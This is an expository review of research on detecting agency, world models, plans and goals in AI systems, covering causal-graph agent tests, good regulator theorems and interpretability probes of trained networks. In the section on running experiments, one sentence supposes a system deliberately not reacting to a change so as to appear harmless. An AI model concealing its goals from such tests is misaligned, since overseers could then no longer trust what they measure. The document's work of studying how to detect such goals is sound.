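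It is also hard to say where the creation process stops. A commenter on Kenton and colleagues' online summary of the paper asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. One of the team answered that humans would have evolved a different reflex in a different kind of world, so the decision behind it was evolution's, and that the same goes for the ant. The team member added that it would be worth identifying "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves, though nobody in the exchange had a definition. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably would not.

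### What counts as a mechanism

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom had worked on *Discovering Agents*, later criticised it for leaving the word "mechanism" undefined. One model of the mouse can treat the cheese's location as a mechanism variable, while another treats it as an ordinary variable that the mouse responds to. Both models describe the same causes and effects, but Algorithm 2 finds an agent only in the first. MacDermott and colleagues' own score, MEG, doesn't need mechanism variables, but it covers only the situations that actually arise. They suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that merely happen to fit the observed behaviour.

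Whether *E. coli* seems to adapt depends on which variables the model includes. If the model contains only the direction in which the cell swims and the sugar it finds, the cell seems to adapt, because it swims somewhere else when someone moves the sugar. But if the model also contains the phosphate count inside the cell, the cell follows the same rule wherever the sugar is. It keeps swimming while the count is up and tumbles otherwise. Moving the sugar changes the rule's input but not the rule. To test whether the rule adapts, someone would have to change what swimming and tumbling do, and on Wentworth's simplified account the cell would then keep following the same rule. With the count in the model, the bacterium, like the thermostat, is an agent only together with the evolution that shaped it.

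In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues suggest identifying mechanisms as whatever stays the same from one round of an interaction to the next, unless somebody intervenes on it or the system learns. A member of the team later thought they should have given this idea more prominence. In their example, a gambling program repeatedly chooses a slot machine and receives a payout. Its rule for choosing in the second round depends on what it chose and won in the first. If we drop the first round's events from the graph and merge the two rounds' mechanisms, we are left with a terminal arrow from the payout mechanism to the rule for choosing.

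By this reasoning, a language model with frozen weights can pass the test. If it plays hundreds of rounds in one conversation and switches machines after the payouts change, its rule for choosing has adapted, even though its weights have not. The same network will fail if each round is a new conversation with no record of earlier ones. In a critique of Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov raised the related difficulty that people can change a policy by reflecting on a single event. The graphs cannot represent this, because a single event is an ordinary variable and ordinary variables cannot affect mechanisms in these graphs.

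We can measure how quickly a system adapts instead of asking for a single verdict. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, uses Dennett's ranking of creatures by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning, or learning from others. A species may take many generations to grow thicker fur, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. The paper places language models at the top because people can teach them things in a prompt and they have already learned a great deal from human writing. It also suggests measuring how much performance a system loses after a change, which changes in its environment it can cope with, and how easily it can be given a new goal. This approach is better suited than Algorithm 2 to systems that learn at several speeds at once, but it doesn't give a clear yes or no.

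### Running the experiments

Like the other approaches, this one needs someone to choose the variables first. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* says that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The variables it identifies as decisions depend on which ones the modeller included. If a model of the mouse's world had one variable for the contents of each square, no single variable would represent the mouse, because the mouse moves between squares. A modeller can include the mouse's choice of direction as a variable only after someone has found the mouse and worked out what it can do.

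The system must also be able to notice the change. If the experimenters move the cheese but never let the mouse find out where it went, even a mouse that wants only cheese will keep going right. A system that does not adapt may have no goal, may not have learned about the change, or may be unable to work out what to do about it. A system with a reason to appear harmless might also notice the change and deliberately not react.

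Habits cause the opposite error. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes fetched a key that no longer opened anything. Under the test for a terminal arrow, still pursuing an object that no longer has any effects is a sign of a final goal, but a habit learned from games seems a more likely explanation here. Kenton and colleagues' proofs avoid this problem by assuming that agents always choose what is best for them, which isn't true of language models.

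Testing every possible arrow can also take too long. Asked about this online, Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, which is roughly the number of possible arrows. But ruling out a single arrow can take many comparisons, because the effect might appear only under one particular setting of all the other variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables have 380 possible arrows between them, and for each arrow the other 18 variables can take 262,144 combinations of values, so a complete search could require about 100 million comparisons. For mechanisms, each comparison also means waiting for the system to finish learning, which may be practical in a simulation but is impossible with an economy.

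Faster methods exist for systems that satisfy further assumptions, and grouping variables would reduce the number of variables. Kenton expected that grouping would not usually hide agency, but he had no results to support this, and the actor-critic example shows that grouping can change the number of agents. In the same discussion, a member of the team wrote that it hardly matters whether practical algorithms exist, because the work is mainly meant to clarify concepts. A critic objected that the paper repeatedly refers to experiments, empirical data and real systems. The team member admitted overstating the point, but replied that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. They added that the experiments are valuable mainly because someone could run them in principle, which helps to ground people's thinking about agency.

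## What competence proves about internal structure

Intervening on a system can be slow or impossible, but it is often easy to see whether the system succeeds. When something keeps succeeding at hard tasks in many different settings, people tend to assume that it contains a model of the world and some way of planning. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether this assumption could be made a theorem: "does agent-like behavior imply agent-like architecture?" (quoted in Altair and colleagues, *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, 2024). If it does, we could tell from a network's performance that it contains a world model and a planner, though we would still have to look inside to find them.

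### The conjecture

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth conjectures that a system very likely contains a world model and a search process if it robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states. He also conjectures that the probability of this approaches 1 as the system gets larger or steers more powerfully. The search process is an internal part that accepts any of a broad range of goals and returns a plan that does well on it, not necessarily by trying every action. The goal going in and the plan coming out must form a Markov blanket around this part, except for random disturbances such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit. The world model must also be a separable part, which takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Wentworth leaves open what these queries look like.

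The conjecture is about internal structure, so Wentworth gives no credit for proofs of behavioural equivalence, which show only that a system acts *as if* it had a model and a goal. A lookup table that lists a planner's action for every possible sequence of observations behaves identically to the planner, so no theorem about behaviour alone can show which of the two a system is.

Garrabrant doesn't regard such a table as a counterexample, because someone has to fill it in, and perhaps nobody could do that without an agent-like search. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in the history that produced it, or in whatever process brought it to people's attention. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that a thermostat is an agent only together with its designers. Allowing for these other locations makes the conjecture easier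 to believe but less useful for inspecting a network, because the architecture might be outside the network.

Altair and colleagues try to state the problem mathematically. They take a large class of programs and a varied class of environments, and imagine running every program in every environment for a time $T$. The environments have to be varied because simple tricks can succeed in simple ones. In a maze without loops, for example, following the left-hand wall always leads to the exit. They then discard every program whose performance falls more than $\varepsilon$ short of the ideal or whose description is longer than $\ell$. The length limit is there to remove lookup tables, which need a row for every sequence of observations. It can't be too strict, because at least one real agent must be short enough to pass. For every program $\pi$ that remains, they would like to prove that

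$$\text{degree of agent structure in }\pi\;\ge\;f(\varepsilon,\ell,T),$$

where $f$ approaches its maximum as the programs run for longer and the limits on error and length get tighter. Anyone who knew a network's size, running time and performance could then calculate the least agent structure it must have. Altair and colleagues don't yet call this a conjecture, because nobody has defined the left-hand side. They say that a disproof would be equally exciting.

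### Blending the model with the plan

Alex Flint replied to Wentworth with a program that reaches the same plans as a well-organised agent but has no separate world model. It starts with any plan, then repeatedly samples some possible models of the world, scores each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjusts the plan slightly to do better in each one, making larger adjustments for models with higher scores. Suppose the evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that a bridge is open. A conventional agent would store this belief and then plan a route. Flint's program shifts the plan towards using the bridge without ever storing the belief, because the adjustments for models with an open bridge outweigh those for models with a closed one.

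Each sampled model is still a model of the world while it lasts, so the example is evidence against the need for a *separate* world model more than against the need for modelling in general. Flint also says that his program will usually need more computation than the agent it imitates. He adds that it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning separate.

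Another of his examples gives some reason to expect this. A central computer sends out robots to collect a resource, and each day it makes more robots like those that collected the most. It is hard to say where this system's world model or planner is. An engineer who wanted faster progress could use video from the robots to train a network that predicts how well any robot policy would do, then search for the policy with the best prediction. The computer would then have an obvious world model and planner, which the engineer added only for speed. Flint himself suspects this is just one of several ways to organise such a system.

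He also suggested two cruder counterexamples. A nuclear bomb reliably changes distant objects, and a virus can leave a whole population coughing. Another commenter, Adam Jermyn, replied that neither steers the world robustly, because a bomb does the same thing whatever its surroundings and a virus that doesn't evolve will fail once immune systems adapt. Natural selection is a harder case because it does adapt. Jermyn was unsure whether it has a world model and a planning process, or whether these are even the right concepts for it.

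### Two good regulator theorems

A much older theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, seems from its title to settle half of the question. They argued that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that its entropy is as low as possible. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of these always respond to the same state in the same way, and they call this rule for choosing a response a model of the system.

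Suppose the outcome is how light a bedroom is, and a blackout blind makes it equally dark in any weather. A regulator that always closes the blind is perfect, and its rule counts as a model of the weather even though it responds the same way to sunshine and snow. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and concludes that having such a rule is not meaningful evidence of having a model. The theorem doesn't cover every good regulator either. If the bedroom also had shutters that worked just as well, a regulator that tossed a coin to choose between them and the blind would be equally good. But it would not follow a fixed rule, and Conant and Ashby set such regulators aside as "unnecessarily complex".

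Wentworth has suggested a way to get a more substantial model. Suppose a system has to store what it has learned before it finds out which of many tasks it will face. If every fact about the world matters to some task, the system can do as well as possible on every task only if it has stored every fact it could have learned.

In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci defend a similar claim but change what "model" means. An observer chooses a *good set*, the combined states of an agent and its environment that count as success. A *regulating set* is a non-empty part of the good set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

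A thermostat shows how they read beliefs from this. Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when the room reaches 22 degrees and on when it reaches 19. The good set contains every combination with a temperature from 19 to 22. Not all of these are safe, because if the heater is on at 22 the room will be at 23 a minute later. The regulating set is

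$$R=\{(\text{on},19),(\text{on},20),(\text{on},21),(\text{off},20),(\text{off},21),(\text{off},22)\}.$$

The belief that goes with a state $x$ of the agent is the set of environment states $y$ that can accompany it in $R$:

$$\psi(x)=\{\,y:(x,y)\in R\,\}.$$

So when the heater is on, we can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees. This interpretation map uses sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. The thermostat's beliefs also update consistently. If the heater is on and the sensor reads 22 degrees, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 22. The thermostat switches to "off", and its new belief, "20, 21 or 22", is vaguer but includes the right answer. Virgo and his co-authors allow this because a reasoner may forget details that it no longer needs.

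They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is being met. Unlike Conant and Ashby's result, this holds for every good regulator, including one that cannot see the whole environment. It also holds when the good set concerns only the agent's own condition, such as its body temperature, so even a system that regulates only itself has a model of its surroundings in this sense.

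The model can be trivial, though. A doorstop has only one state, so it always has the same belief, that the world is somewhere in the regulating set. The theorem also covers a detective, whose beliefs depend on each clue and witness, and it doesn't measure the difference between the two. Virgo and his co-authors therefore reject Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that designing a regulator requires building a model first.

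They also think that the model depends on the observer as much as on the system. The dynamics are physical facts, but the observer decides where the agent ends, what counts as good and, if there are several regulating sets, which one to use. The definition of a regulating set treats the agent and the environment alike, so we could also call the room the regulator. At 19 degrees the room would then "believe", correctly, that the heater is on. The theorem fails Wentworth's standard because it would hold for the thermostat whatever was inside its case.

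### Extracting a world model from choices

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by assuming success at many tasks. Their agent acts in a world with finitely many states, all of which it can see. The world's rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Its goal may be a sequence of steps, such as getting to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. The only rationality assumption is that, for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

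Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that one can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is one half and the agent can handle goals of depth 201, the error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and at most 0.10 for one that achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate.

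Their proof is a recipe for getting the estimate. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 30 per cent of the time, and we want to learn this figure from the robot's choices. We give it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- It starts by pushing, and then the door opens *at most* $k$ times in ten tries.
- It starts by waiting, and then the door opens *more than* $k$ times in ten tries.

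The opening move doesn't count as a try, but it reveals which option the robot has chosen. If $k$ is 2, the door will open at most $k$ times with probability 0.38, so a perfect robot waits. If $k$ is 3, that probability rises to 0.65, so the robot pushes. The switch at 3 out of 10 suggests that the door opens about 30 per cent of the time. A robot with $\delta=0.5$ might switch at 2, 3 or 4. More tries give a more precise estimate, so we can learn more from agents that can handle longer goals. The robot doesn't have to finish, because the recipe uses only its first move. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the rules of the whole world.

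The theorem does not apply to agents that need to succeed only in the next step. If a robot has to light a lamp by pressing one of two buttons once, it needs to know only which button is more likely to work. It would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 90 and 80 per cent or 2 and 1 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals does not narrow down what any individual probability could be.

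They tested a simplified version of the recipe on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on random walks of different lengths, ten agents for each length, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The table gives the average error for some of these lengths.

| Steps of training | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
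|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

For comparison, the probabilities of the outcomes that could actually happen averaged at least 0.2. Asking about longer goals hardly reduced the error after a depth of about 100, presumably because most of the remaining error came from the agents' own ignorance of the world. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the recipe still worked well.

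However, these agents were built to have world models. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training and used them to plan. The recipe had access only to their choices, so the experiment fairly tests whether it can recover a model known to exist. The experiment doesn't test whether a system designed without a world model would acquire one.

The theorem implies only that the policy of such a system would contain the information, if the system became general enough. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses this information to plan or for anything else. A giant table with a row for every combination of history and goal would have the same policy as a planner, and the recipe would extract the same probabilities from it. The theorem also assumes a world without hidden states, and Wentworth rules out solutions that make this assumption.

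It is still better evidence of a model than either good regulator theorem provides, because the estimates are of the world's real probabilities, which an observer can't choose freely. Richens and colleagues contrast this with classic theorems in decision theory that assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent from its choices. An observer may be able to assign these even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing.

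The real probabilities don't quite answer Wentworth's original question, because an agent may have false beliefs. Richens and colleagues therefore describe a variant in which the agent only has to be competent according to its own world model. The recipe then returns that model, mistakes included, so for Levine's drone it would return the map with the mislabelled highway. But this variant assumes that the agent has a world model, so it can't be used to prove that the agent has one.

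Even a competent agent may know little about rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 1 per cent and goals of depth 201, the theorem guarantees only that the agent's error is at most about 0.01, which is as large as the probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still badly misjudge the risk of a rare accident. It may also lack causal knowledge, because if two things always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which one causes the other, until somebody intervenes on one of them. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts to a large enough range of such interventions must have learned a causal model. Adapting to new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

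### Counting the information in a policy

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find the goals in this theorem unnatural and ask what one can learn from success at a single, more ordinary goal. Their agent collects rewards in a world with $n$ states and $m$ actions. It can see the current state, has no memory, and follows the best possible rule for choosing an action in each state. They imagine an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the world and considers every set of transition probabilities equally likely. If this observer finds out which rule is best, they learn exactly

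$$n\log_2 m\ \text{bits}$$

about the world.

With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ possible rules for choosing an action in each state, and in almost every world exactly one of them is best. Each rule is best in an equal share of the possible worlds, because a world where one rule is best can be turned into a world where another is best by swapping the effects of the two actions wherever the rules differ. Learning which rule is best therefore narrows the possible worlds to a fraction $1/m^n$ of them, a gain of $n\log_2 m$ bits. A thermostat that senses only cold or warm and turns a heater on or off has four possible rules, so learning the best one provides two bits. The result holds for any reward that depends only on the state and is not the same in every state, and for all the usual ways of adding up rewards over time.

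This is not much information. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, the best rule provides about 46 bits, while a full description of the world requires 1,900 independent probabilities. Writing the rule as a table with one action per state takes exactly as many bits as the rule provides, so a plain table contains all the information the theorem guarantees, without a world model in Wentworth's sense. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form the information takes inside an agent.

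Their result applies even to an agent that cares only about the next step, as long as it could start in any state. This is consistent with what Richens and colleagues proved about short-sighted agents. Learning that the left of two buttons is more likely to work rules out half of the possible worlds, but the left button's chance of working could still be anything between 0 and 1.

An older theorem concerns what a controller must know about the current state of the world instead of its rules. In 2004 Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd considered a controller that acts once to make the world's state less uncertain. Let $X$ be the state beforehand and $A$ the action. The reduction in entropy, $\Delta H$, then satisfies

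$$\Delta H\le\Delta H_{\text{blind}}+I(X;A),$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the greatest reduction that any controller could achieve without information about the state, whatever the starting probabilities. The last term is the mutual information between the state and the action.

Suppose a dial is equally likely to be at any of eight positions, and a controller can turn it by any amount. Without seeing the dial, the controller can't make its final position any more predictable, so the blind term is zero. If the controller learns only which half of the dial the pointer is in (one bit), it can narrow the final position to four possibilities. To put the pointer reliably at zero, it needs all three bits. A ball in a bowl is the opposite case. It ends up at the bottom without any controller, so the blind term accounts for the whole reduction in uncertainty. The theorem separates what a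 system achieves through information from what would have happened anyway, but it doesn't require the controller to predict anything, because responding to the pointer's current position is enough.

None of these results excludes lookup tables. One can sometimes do that by comparing the length of a program with the number of questions it answers correctly. Suppose a table has $M$ entries, counting inputs and outputs, and that entry $i$ appears $n_i$ times. Even with the best possible abbreviations, storing them takes at least

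$$\sum_i n_i\log_2\frac{M}{n_i}$$

bits. If all the entries are different, this is $M\log_2 M$, which reaches a million bits at about 63,000 entries. So if a program a million bits long answers about 31,500 different questions correctly, and all the answers are different too, it can't be a table of this kind.

The argument assumes that the table stores every input. If the questions come in a known order, a table can list just the answers and be shorter. Many real programs combine some calculation with a small table. And a program that isn't a table doesn't have to be a planner. For example, "follow the left-hand wall" is a very short rule that solves infinitely many mazes without planning.

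Flint's blended program is short but slow to run, so a limit on length doesn't exclude it either. Altair and colleagues would need to limit computing time as well, as Kosoy wants to do in her measure of agency. Nobody has yet proved that such a limit would force a program to separate modelling from planning.

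## Looking inside trained networks

A trained network is the easiest place to look for the parts these theorems leave hidden. Researchers already know its inputs and outputs, so they don't have to search for its boundary. They can record every number inside it, run it again on the same input, and change any of the numbers to see what happens. The hard part is working out what the numbers represent.

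### What a linear probe can prove

The standard tool is a *linear probe*. When a network processes an input, each of its units takes a value, called an activation. Researchers train a probe, which is a much simpler model, to guess some fact from these activations. To find out whether a maze-solving network registers where the cheese is, for example, they run it on thousands of mazes and record the activations $g$ each time. For every possible answer $k$ the probe has a list of weights $w_k$, and it picks the answer with the highest score

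$$l_k=w_k\cdot g.$$

If the probe does well on mazes it was not trained on, the activations contain the cheese's position in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the information. For example, lighting may affect many units in a network that names dog breeds, so a probe could tell from them whether the dog is indoors, even if that never affects the breed the network names. The probe may also compute the information itself. The picture of the maze already shows where the cheese is, so a powerful probe could find the cheese even in a network that merely copied the picture. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and train the same probe on the raw input for comparison.

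A stronger test is to intervene, for instance by adding $w_k$ to the activations and checking whether the network then behaves as if $k$ were true. Any large enough disturbance can change what a network does, so researchers have to compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. The grid map that Arghal and colleagues read from a language model was mostly accurate, but it failed this test when they altered a single layer.

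### Beliefs in small transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for beliefs in a setting where they could calculate the right ones. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next symbol from simple random sources. They illustrate the calculation with a source that repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone who starts reading partway through gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the next digit is 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit. The reader should then expect a random digit next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If another 1 follows, the reader can be certain that the fixed 0 is next.

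With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For a source called Mess3, whose states are harder to tell apart, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief for every input and fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations at each position to that belief. The map's outputs formed the same fractal, even when the researchers fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting alone had not produced the fractal.

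Another source emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. An observer can hold 36 possible beliefs about this source, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. In a network trained only to predict the next bit, distances between representations matched distances between beliefs ($R^2=0.95$) much better than distances between next-bit predictions ($R^2=0.31$), so the network did not simply merge beliefs that give the same odds. Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations from all the layers to find this pattern, because no single layer contained it.

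Their linear map is an interpretation map with little freedom in how it assigns beliefs, because the source determines the correct ones. The restriction to linear maps matters because any network that stores the whole input contains the belief in some form. Good prediction does not guarantee a linear representation, since someone has built a transformer by hand that predicts the second source perfectly without one. But Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the network, and they say they did not test whether it uses these representations for Bayesian updating.

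Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked for the updating itself. Bayes' rule revises the previous belief one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer's attention mechanism combines information from all the earlier symbols at once. In a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3, they found that attention computes something close to

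$$\bar r=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\left(\pi\,T^{|z_s}\,T^{\,d-s}-\pi\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any symbols arrive, and $d$ is the current position. $T^{|z_s}$ represents what the symbol at position $s$ reveals about the hidden state, and $T^{\,d-s}$ accounts for that evidence going out of date as the state changes. Each symbol adds its own correction, as though the others had never appeared. For one version of Mess3, each symbol gets 55 per cent of the weight of the symbol after it. The result is a different fractal from the correct one, and the rest of the layer then turns it into nearly correct beliefs.

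Piotrowski and colleagues derived the attention weights from theory, and the trained network's weights matched them closely. This is good evidence about how the network arrives at its beliefs, although they only compared weights and did not intervene on the network. It also shows that a network's states can change almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires without the network ever applying the rule to its previous belief.

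Networks may need beliefs about several things at once. Two unrelated coins, each biased towards either heads or tails, have four possible combinations, so a joint belief about them takes three independent numbers, while separate beliefs take two. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) ran five sources in parallel and merged their outputs into a single symbol, so nothing in the data marked the sources as separate. A joint belief about these sources takes $3^5-1=242$ numbers, and separate beliefs take 10. About 10 dimensions held 95 per cent of the variation in the trained network's activations, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135 to hold as much. Each source had its own set of directions, at right angles to those of the others. When the sources interacted in ways that separate beliefs cannot capture, the network still learned separate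 beliefs first and added dimensions only later in training.

### Beliefs in language models

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a real language model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They gave it long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next one roughly matched the curve. Linear probes identified which of nine means the curve had, with an accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's predictions soon centred on the new mean, but were too spread out and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again. A sensible observer would also be less certain for a while after such a jump.

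Sarfati and colleagues also tried to change the model's belief. To shift it from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500, they added half the difference between the average activations for 300 and for 700. The resulting predictions were centred on 500 but far too spread out, because the activations for the means in between lie on a curve, and adding this difference moves the activations in a straight line off that curve. Moving them along the curve kept the spread much closer to the correct one. The intervention confirmed the reading, but it reveals little about how the rest of the model uses the belief, because they made these changes in the last layer, whose activations determine the output almost directly.

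Nobody knows what the hidden states are in ordinary text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for them in Google's Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Levinson grouped related features and found 13 groups whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron. Three features that simply respond to three kinds of text will also trace out a triangle, so Levinson tested whether a position in the shape predicted the next word better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

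Intervention gave much weaker support. Levinson pushed the activations towards one corner and had another language model judge whether the resulting text fitted that corner's description. Four of the five groups were not tested because their corners had no description that the judge could reliably recognise. The fifth scored 0.419, higher than any other group, but one of the random groups scored 0.358. The fifth group's corners seem to stand for third-, first- and second-person text, and the judge could not recognise the second-person corner even in unaltered samples. These results fall far short of reading a language model's beliefs about its situation.

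### Plans for pushing boxes

The best evidence for an internal planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) examines a network that learned the game from rewards alone. Its designers gave it a grid of activations that lines up with the board and several rounds of computation before each move, but no built-in world model or planner.

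Bush and colleagues guessed that a planner would store, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible value for each. Probes that read only the 32 activations for a square predicted both facts far better than probes that read the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes between boxes and targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped an obvious route that would have failed. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five moves before acting, the extra rounds of computation improved its plans.

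They then tried to change the plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a longer one. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the network then solved by taking the long route.

| Layer changed | Player's route: probe vectors | Player's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
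|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, so the results of an intervention can be misleading without a comparison. The probe's vectors still did much better in most cases. In an earlier study from 2024, Erik Jenner and others found signs of look-ahead in a chess-playing network, but Bush and colleagues note that the study did not investigate whether the network could plan more generally.

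In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. They found they could read the plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square, and a high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. To check this, they erased what the channels had carried over from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 channels that store routes reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of the route channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent. Editing the route channels for boxes and the player made the network choose a different move 88.1 per cent of the time.

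The weights that connect these channels show how a plan forms:

1. The network marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Some weights extend each route by a square at a time. Activity in a "right" channel spreads to the right if the route started from a box, and to the left if it started from a target.
3. Weaker weights pass activity between channels for different directions, so a route can turn when it cannot continue straight on.
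4. Obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extended the route carry these values back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another route take over.
5. Where routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to help the network solve a larger level. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and on a much larger board it could not keep long routes intact. After they made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, it solved a 40-by-40 level. They found similar channels and weights in four other networks that had been trained separately. They could not work out what 21 of the 96 channels do.

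### Plans in language models

Language models have no internal grid that lines up with the world, so it is harder to know where to look for a plan. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict a language model's upcoming moves on their grids. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time. It got all of the next five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Predictions of the next few moves were better after the model had reasoned in writing, but predictions of five or more moves were better before it had. This may mean that the model starts with a rough idea of the whole route and then concentrates on the next step. Without an intervention, we also cannot rule out that the probe picked up regularities in the routes that play no part in how the model chooses them.

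Poetry offers a cleaner case. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and found that the model's activations already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it started the second line. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with a new method that translates activations into text. The method uses two more copies of the language model. One, the describer, writes a description of a set of activations, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which pushes the describer to include whatever the activations contain. In the versions tested, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in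 the activations.

The description of the activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and turned both versions back into activations. They then added the difference to the model's own activations at that point. About half the time, the second line ended with one of the new words, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other results were odd, so the edit did not always produce a coherent new plan. They acknowledge that adding activations for "mouse" might make the word more likely to appear anywhere, whether or not the model had planned for it.

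### The search for goals

Work on goals began with a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In 2023 Ulisse Mini and others identified eleven channels in the network that tracked where the cheese was, and by editing them could partly redirect the network to other squares. The channels held the location of the cheese, which is closer to a belief than a goal, though people often describe this work as editing a goal. A mouse misled about where the cheese is still wants cheese. To change the goal, one would have to make the network look for something else.

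The same is true of the Sokoban network. Some of its channels show where the targets are, but no known channel represents the aim of getting boxes onto them. That aim seems to be implicit in the weights that start routes from boxes and targets and connect those routes.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifier failed. The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A network's weights determine how it sorts any example, so one could usually tell which task a network had learned by running it on examples from both. The classifier's failure shows only that one way of reading weights doesn't work. A network that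 sorts points into two groups also probably lacks a goal in the sense that matters for agents.

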